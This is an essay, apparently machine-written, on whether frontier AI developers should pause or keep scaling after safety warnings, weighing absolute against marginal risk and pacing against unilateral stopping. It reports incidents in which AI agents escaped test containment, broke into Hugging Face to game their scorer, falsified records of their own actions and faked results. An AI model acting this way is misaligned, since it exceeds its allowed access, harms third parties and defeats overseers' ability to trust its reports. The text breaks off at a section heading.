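# Whether frontier AI developers should keep scaling after safety warnings

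## The choice a developer faces after a safety warning

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. All of them depend on scaling, which means making models more capable by using more computing power, more data and better algorithms, including algorithms that AI helps to find. Sometimes a developer receives a safety warning, which is evidence or testimony that continuing may cause severe harm. It can then carry on regardless, add safeguards, hold back a product, delay or pause its training, or leave the field. People who agree about the evidence still disagree about what the developer should do, mostly because its rivals may continue even if it stops.

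*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to compress the information in a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. A developer can scale one stage without scaling the other, so a company that announces a halt may have stopped scaling only one of them.

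The pace of this work has become a concern because AI now does a growing share of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) finished 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the harder jobs of writing code for running models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives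 METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated doubling is uncertain, because the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### The frontier and the safety range

Slow human research used to leave gaps between one model and the next. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collects remarks by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who points out that researchers used those gaps to probe what a new model could do and to build defences. If AI closes those gaps, safety work has to move faster too or fall behind.

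The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, pictures AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer must keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation shows the developer roughly where it ends. When the frontier is about to pass that limit, the developer needs what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back until the range has grown. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a rather weak flashlight, and they must be willing to stand still until the lamp has melted the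 slime in their way.

Acceleration gives a developer less time before the frontier reaches the edge of the safety range, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the edge is 6 units above the frontier and rises 1 unit a month, while the frontier rises 2. The frontier reaches the edge in six months. If AI doubles the frontier's speed but not the speed of safety research, that takes two months. Even if AI doubles both, the developer has three months instead of six.

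Carlsmith rightly calls this a toy model, since capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and developers differ in both. The model also leaves out the fact that nobody can directly measure where the edge is. A safety warning is a reason to think the edge is nearer than the developer had supposed, and such reasons vary considerably in quality.

### Four kinds of warning

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as Critical. This test result mattered because OpenAI had made an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place or work stops. Tests can provide a warning before anyone is harmed, and other people can repeat them if the developer gives them access. But their results may be inconclusive. Axios reported in *OpenAI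 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, which is a weaker finding than that Astra had reached it. Competent reviewers can also interpret the same results differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

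An incident is harder to dispute because the behaviour has already occurred. The leading example is the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, described below, which showed that a developer's agents could escape containment and work together against a third party. The attack could not establish what a stronger model would do under other conditions, and it did only modest damage, so the risk of catastrophe remains an inference.

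Staff dissent draws on information the public never sees. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the dangers of accelerating progress and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such testimony deserves weight because it runs against the employer's commercial interest, although slowing down along with everyone else would hurt a company's business less than slowing down alone. Insiders' numerical estimates deserve less weight. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the July 2026 letter in which employees of the leading developers asked for the means to slow AI down, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, and described the basis for that figure as "very approximate vibes". Resignations are weaker evidence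 still unless the person explains them. Axios counted several among OpenAI's senior safety staff by August but didn't give their reasons.

The last kind of warning comes from outside the companies. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause, and cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had called the summer's incidents a "wake-up call". Outsiders have no revenue to protect, but most of them rely on what the companies have published, so a letter like this adds pressure and interpretation rather than new facts. Outsiders with real access can add new facts, and METR's work on the July incident is a good example.

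### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests and expected each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet, and over several days broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

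Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many agents had received impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their results. The agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, although they did experiment with falsifying the records of their own actions. Some refused to take part, while others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

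The researchers depended heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to go through transcripts far too long for people to read. The investigation's scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, so the public must rely mainly on what the company says about them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". When OpenAI later ran the model with the instructions and software it uses in the public ChatGPT product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some tests. The company also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. OpenAI had these protections but had not switched them on for the original tests. One of its teams had also seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled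 a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. In Carlsmith's terms, a developer's safety range depends on which of its safeguards it has switched on and on who reads the alerts.

In response to both the incident and the Astra result, OpenAI quarantined the internal model, stopped many research jobs until it could secure them, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

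Rivals had reason to see this as their problem too. Anthropic reviewed its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These incidents were milder in one respect, because Anthropic said Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access and a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in that batch; it had gone unnoticed for seven months. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent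 root-cause investigations*.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capability could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The incident does not prove this forecast. But companies have reason to treat the warning as their own even if the forecast is wrong, because several of them train agents in similar ways and the companies that checked for problems found some.

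### What a developer can do

The mildest response is to continue. Anthropic took roughly this position in August 2026, when it said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report. A developer that doubts its safeguards can add more, which in Carlsmith's picture extends the safety range while frontier capabilities keep advancing.

A developer can also withhold release, as OpenAI did when it slowed the launch of Astra, or offer a model to selected partners first. These steps protect the public from misuse, but they do much less about the danger that appeared in July, because the model mainly responsible was never going to be released and caused damage from inside the company.

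Delaying training directly affects frontier development. OpenAI delayed its largest run, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026. A pause goes further, because the developer halts capability development but intends to resume it later. The word is used for measures of very different scope. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one stage of training on certain models, and smaller experiments continued, whereas Sanders was asking the companies to stop developing AI altogether. Many in the industry prefer to speak of pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up, without halting it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing has no fixed length and means developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

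Last comes exit, permanently ceasing to develop frontier models, whether by closing, changing business or joining another project.

A developer that slows or stops without assurance that its rivals will do the same is exercising unilateral restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith describes two forms. A developer with a lead can use it for safety work and stay ahead, or it can slow down knowing it will fall behind. The second is much harder to argue for, and whether it makes sense depends partly on which risk the developer is trying to reduce.

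### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of catastrophe that a developer's own models create. Marginal risk is what the developer adds to the risk that would exist anyway because of its rivals. Carlsmith's essay has an example, originally about two countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if A builds superintelligence first, 60% if B does, and 10% if neither rushes. For A, the sums are these:

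- Absolute risk of rushing: 50%.
- Marginal risk of rushing: 50 − 60 = −10 percentage points if B rushes anyway, but 50 − 10 = +40 points if B would have held back.

On the first line, A has a strong reason to stop whatever B does. On the second, going ahead either saves lives in expectation or is a disaster, and A cannot know which without forecasting what B will do. The expected saving of lives also depends on A's belief that its own work is safer than B's. Carlsmith lists that belief among the usual reasons both sides end up racing, and they cannot both be right.

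## The case for stopping, alone if need be

Some people think a developer in A's position should not do that sum, or should expect a different answer from it. They think a company that believes the warnings should stop building more capable models whatever its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander nicknamed this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in an essay opposing it in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander says SURA's supporters hold that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, that safety-minded employees should resign whatever their role, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI without waiting for others. He adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

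Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, define the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and move staff to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If nobody follows, the company would resume training. By contrast, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the campaigning think tank, calls on Anthropic to immediately stop its drive for AI that builds its own successors, and to push for a law that makes its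 competitors stop too.

Other people who fear the same catastrophe want governments to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide shutdown, and the campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty. One company's exit would not satisfy them, because they think any company that continues is dangerous. But wanting a law doesn't settle what a company should do before one exists. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. That view is a good reason to want rules, but a much weaker one for a company to keep training before they exist.

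### The missing method and the fog

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most sweeping argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts enormous numbers of internal values until the outputs score well, and nobody can read off from those values what the system will want.
2. Training for one thing tends to produce a taste for something else. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and they ended up liking sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories.
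3. A much smarter AI with odd goals would have reasons to take the resources people need, and it would win.
4. Engineers can test their remedies only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. The remedies must then work the first time on one that is strong enough.

The book concludes, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Careful and careless companies both use current techniques, so on this view a company that is more careful than its rivals would still kill everyone, only more slowly.

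This year's events support the early steps of the argument better than its conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a look back at the book's first year, says that Anthropic "stumbled upon" state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model, and that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The Hugging Face attack was also a clear case of training producing an unwanted goal, since the agents were trying to trick their scorer. But OpenAI's later tests with its ordinary safeguards suggest that care does change how present models behave. Nobody can test beforehand whether it would change how a far more capable model behaves.

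Häggström's case for stopping requires less certainty than this. Replying to Amodei's September essay, he compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see. He wrote that Amodei's pacing was like slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Häggström then revised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return, and each wait adds its full 14 days, the policy gains 6 × 14 = 84 days.

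A car with good brakes needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 40 metres from 85 and 14 metres from 50. A driver who can see less than one metre ahead cannot stop in time from any of these speeds, so slowing down prevents the fall only when the stopping distance is shorter than the distance the driver can see. For a developer, the stopping distance corresponds to the time it takes to notice a dangerous ability, understand it and halt. At OpenAI, nearly two months passed between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face.

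The fog image comes from Yoshua Bengio. *Stop AI Now*, an essay by one of Bengio's former master's students, admits that the fog may hide no cliff, but adds that if there is one, it could be anywhere. People who favour pacing would say that the fog is thinner than Häggström suggests, because tests give some view of what lies ahead. The comparison also leaves out that a developer that stops, unlike a driver who brakes, is still in danger from rivals that keep going.

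How much this matters depends on how likely disaster is. A commenter discussing *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic Institute publication, argued that a company should stop if doom is nearly certain, since stopping can't make things worse. If the odds are somewhere in the middle, the commenter said, a company with better safety methods than its rivals may have reason to keep racing. Much of the testimony from inside Anthropic falls in that middle range. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Ali (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still has no plan that solves the problem. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) points out that Amodei has acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens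 inside their models. These admissions are alarming, but not knowing how to make AI safe does not imply that every attempt must fail.

Mowshowitz respects the arguments for near-certain doom but is not fully convinced. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker rejects them outright. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years and thinks companies can reduce the risk by paying for monitoring and delays. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) Amodei's disagreement is narrower, because he accepts that a company should stop if it thinks safety is impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as saying that AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

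### Imposing a risk nobody agreed to

A 10% chance of killing everyone is enough to support a moral argument for stopping. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The complaint is that the companies are risking other people's lives without their consent. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but still finds building AI that carries this risk rather evil on deontological grounds.

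Lack of consent alone doesn't make it wrong to impose a risk. Drivers and airlines endanger strangers every day without asking each of them, but those risks are small, most of the people exposed also benefit from travel, and public authorities set limits. None of these justifications applies to a company that accepts a one-in-ten chance of human extinction on its own judgement.

Defenders of the race have a decent answer based on marginal risk, which is that people might well choose the careful company over a more dangerous rival if asked. To reject this answer, one has to believe that imposing the risk is wrong even when doing so lowers the total risk. Alexander does not believe that, and most people who judge acts purely by their consequences won't either.

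### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers dealt with this excuse long before AI companies used it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work but hates chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to find him a job developing them. If George declines, the job will go to a keener chemist who will advance the research faster. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, and that requiring George to abandon his deepest commitments whenever doing so would have better consequences destroys his integrity.

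George's position is very close to that of a safety researcher with an offer from a frontier developer. The comparison fits a company less well, because a company has no integrity to lose in quite this sense. People harmed by the keener chemist's work might also reasonably wish that George had taken the job.

Derek Parfit's answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which doesn't depend on George's feelings, is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, because they killed him together. Similarly, if several developers together cause a catastrophe that they could have prevented by all stopping, none of them can excuse itself by saying that the others would have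 caused it anyway. But this leaves open what one developer should do if its withdrawal would make the catastrophe more likely.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people share blame for a harm when they intentionally take part in the collective act that causes it, so the crews who bombed Dresden shared responsibility for the firestorm even though the city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown. This applies more readily to employees than to companies, because employees of one developer knowingly work on a common project, while rival developers are trying to beat each other.

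Together these answers seriously weaken the excuse that "someone else will do it". They do less to show that stopping is the best choice, because the replacement might be worse. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tries to make that further case in *Contra Scott on SURA* by applying the Golden Rule and Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If governments don't agree on a general pause, Alexander's fallback plan is for safety-minded companies to build up as large a lead as possible, pause together near the point of danger, work on safety, and release their AI just before the others catch up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and a crudely nationalist race, since under both, whoever believes they are the good guys should accelerate, and if everyone who believed that did so, everyone would race.

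That is a good objection to the plan as a general rule, although Buterin says he has only medium confidence in it. The objection is a weaker guide when some people have already refused to follow the rule. If every developer that fears catastrophe stops, only those that don't fear it will be left developing frontier AI.

Alexander presses this point in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He writes that war is evil but nobody should tell Ukraine to surrender alone, and that a country can favour mutual nuclear disarmament without giving up its own weapons first. Pace offers a different analogy. Drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward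 the citizens' militia or arrest it as well.

Pace is right that the comparison with Ukraine omits a danger, since Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to wipe out the people it defends, whereas a careful developer's AI might. But Pace judges the militia as a government would if it were strong enough to deal with both the militia and the cartels. The lone developer is in the militia's position, and no government has yet dealt with the cartels. Pace therefore does better at showing why a government should stop every company than what one company should do before that happens.

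### Shutting down as a signal

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the replacement objection's assumption that rivals and governments would carry on as before if a leading company stopped. It imagines a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announcing that it is closing because it doesn't know how to make its product safe and doesn't want to be responsible for human extinction. A warning alone could be dismissed as marketing, but it would be hard to say that of a company that gave up its whole business. At least three AI companies have said, in effect, that they might prefer to slow down but that others would continue, so if one of them stopped, the rest would have less of an excuse.

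Carlsmith's invented figures (a 60% risk if only B rushes, 10% if neither does) show how persuasive the signal would have to be. Let q be the chance that A's example persuades B to hold back:

- Risk if A rushes: 50%.
- Risk if A stops: 60 − 50q per cent.

Stopping is safer once q is above 20%. If A's care helps less than A hopes, so that the risk from rushing is 58%, the threshold falls to 4%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's low opinion of careful development therefore needs much less confidence in signals to favor stopping than someone who trusts Anthropic's methods.

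No frontier developer has shut down over the risk of extinction, so any value for q is a guess. The essay says a shutdown probably wouldn't produce coordination or sensible regulation on its own. One commenter thinks only OpenAI or Anthropic could do this credibly, because most people would assume any other company was failing and making excuses. Others, commenting on a copy of *A frontier AI company should shut down*, think a shutdown would work only alongside visible signs of danger, or worry that Anthropic's closure would now look like a defeat by the White House. The summer's incidents have made the danger more visible, but they don't reduce the suspicion that a company has other reasons to quit.

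A shutdown would also end the company's safety research. According to the essay, the company could instead spend its entire budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out, studying existing models and negotiating access to newer ones. METR's investigation at OpenAI showed that such access is possible, but six days in another company's offices is a poor substitute for having the model.

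A temporary halt avoids much of this loss. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If talks fail and China is determined to race, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing. Irving's plan is reversible too. But a signal persuades because the sender gives something up, and a company that can call off its pause gives up much less than one that closes. A short pause might also look like ordinary caution.

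According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks that calls for a company to stop alone hurt even the prospects of a global pause. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of these calls to help on balance, but isn't sure. One alternative is for companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this is any easier than pausing, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. Irving's own plan faces a milder version of this problem when deciding whether anyone has followed.

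### What a careful company gives the race

Even a company that never influences a government may be speeding up its rivals. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei worked at OpenAI, where he and other safety-minded researchers trained larger and larger language models. They also helped work out the scaling laws that the whole industry now relies on to predict how much models will improve with more data and computing power.

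Careful companies also attract people. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that OpenAI once drew talent through its non-profit structure and that Anthropic now does so by talking publicly about safety, which appeals to people who might otherwise have stayed out of the race. It also alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists are far less frank about extinction in private. The Future of Life Institute complains specifically about legitimacy. Its chair, Max Tegmark, calls "supposedly 'responsible'" Anthropic the guiltiest of the companies because it warns of extinction in public while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute adds that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, citing Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

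All this counts against participation only if the race would not have gained the same people, methods and respectability some other way. Some of the researchers might have gone to OpenAI or Google instead and been less careful there. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects the company to have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters.

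A developer that defends itself by saying that others would build the same thing anyway needs to explain how its presence can greatly affect the safety of the race while hardly affecting its speed. Both could be true if rivals could easily replace its engineers but not its caution. That may be true, but it is harder to believe of a company that recruits some of the field's best researchers and, on METR's estimate, has roughly doubled its own pace.

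## The case for staying at the frontier while others race

Dario Amodei concedes that a careful company at the frontier speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic should stay there anyway, because leaving would give the lead to less careful companies, and because a leader can influence its rivals to adopt safer practices. Executives at other companies make similar arguments, but Anthropic has put its version into a formal policy.

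Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. That was a promise about absolute risk. The company dropped it in February 2026 and gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

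1. The chance of catastrophe depends on what all the developers do, so society should care about the total risk and not just one company's share.
2. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place, others may carry on without strong ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
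5. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all held back but holding back alone achieves little. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In step 3, the standard of care drops as soon as the company pauses. If that company was the fastest, the pace will also slow, at least until the others catch up.

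In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic apply the same reasoning to a pause by a single company. They write that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is and would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

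The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing. They apply to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. The argument for staying at the frontier is about a close race against a careless rival, and in that case Anthropic promises no delay, though it says it would strongly consider one.

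### A story every developer can tell

Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the same view among executives and researchers across the industry, even though OpenAI's chief scientist had just written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and officials also worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

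Sam Altman used this reasoning in 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI later that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. When Musk presented his company xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but thought this unrealistic and so hoped to build it in a good way. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all attempts to improve on the existing developers, but they also added three developers to the race.

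In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), writes that the leaders share the excuse that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on those grounds, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

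Like the two countries in Carlsmith's example, developers that each think they are the safest cannot all be right. But to have a case for staying, a company only has to be safer than whoever would take its place. If the most careless company would take it, every other company meets that condition.

So the argument needs a comparison that does not come from the company making it. CA23, who is otherwise a critic of Anthropic's strategy, considers Anthropic's models obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. The summer's incidents suggest the same, although Anthropic was slow to notice one of its own. But Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. If it can't tell how careful its rivals are, it should not be very sure that it is more careful.

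The claim that rivals would continue is better supported, since some companies just behind the frontier would surely treat a leader's pause as a chance to overtake. But a company can slow down alone. OpenAI is still one of the leading developers after its two-week pause in August, and Anthropic has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It remains plausible that no company can stop for long without losing its place.

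### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic can lower the risk from everyone's models compared with a world in which Anthropic did not exist. He calls this the race to the top. By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to make the rest of the industry adopt them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The case for staying would be rather bleak if the only benefit were keeping a worse company out of first place.

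Amodei's main example of how Anthropic can influence other companies is hiring. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that these companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better when it has detailed analyses of the risks.

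The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own experience. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that this evidence could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so other companies may get a false impression of what matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

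His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that its rivals respond by speeding up in both races. Amodei partly agrees. He sees a real tension, because the strategy works better for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

Suppose, for illustration, that the practices that spread from Anthropic cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, while the faster race leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by a proportion r. The overall risk is then multiplied by 0.8 × (1 + r), so Anthropic's presence helps only if r is below 25%. If the practices cut the risk by just a twentieth, r has to stay below about 5%. Mowshowitz thinks the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards is still woefully inadequate, which implies that the cut is small. Someone who thinks good engineering and moderate caution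 will solve most of the problem should expect a larger cut and can accept a faster race.

Amodei offers Anthropic's record as evidence that it doesn't simply put speed first. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, reports his defence that the company held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. These decisions cost revenue, but holding back a release need not slow research. In March, 130 Anthropic research staff who already had access to an early version of Mythos were polled about its effect on their work. The median respondent estimated that the model let them produce around four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark, who report the poll, expect the true figure was somewhat lower.

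Amodei also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz stresses this point, and I expect most critics to do the same. A company in second place can still publish its methods, tell candidates what it stands for and show customers that careful products sell, without pushing the frontier outwards. It would lose some recruits and attention. Those losses matter, but given the footnote, Anthropic has a much better argument for staying near the frontier than for leading it.

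### Whether safety research needs frontier models

A company that falls far behind may also lose the means to do useful safety research. Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or hacking. Today's models can, and he describes them as an almost endless gold mine of insight.

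He has a good point about what researchers can study, since nobody could have learned how hundreds of agents organise an attack from models that could not carry one out. Capable models can also do some of the research themselves. Favaro and Clark describe an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly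 to full-scale models.

The argument shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they need to build them. METR's investigators, for example, studied OpenAI's agents without training anything. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with the kind of continuing access employees have, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. If that arrangement spreads, a company that stopped building frontier models could still study them. However, it would need its rivals' permission, and it could not test a new training method on a frontier model whenever it liked.

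If current models hold almost endless insight, researchers could spend years studying them before needing a stronger one, which also weakens the case for building stronger models now. Anthropic's experience suggests that the frontier is already moving too fast for some of this research. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help people make biological weapons. The results of such studies remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study is finished.

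One reason to stay at the frontier is to defend against new models, which old models can't do. In its first weeks, Project Glasswing used Mythos to find more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software. Defenders benefit from getting such a model before attackers do, but they also have to fix the flaws, and Favaro and Clark say that fixing has already become the bottleneck.

### What has spread to rivals and into law

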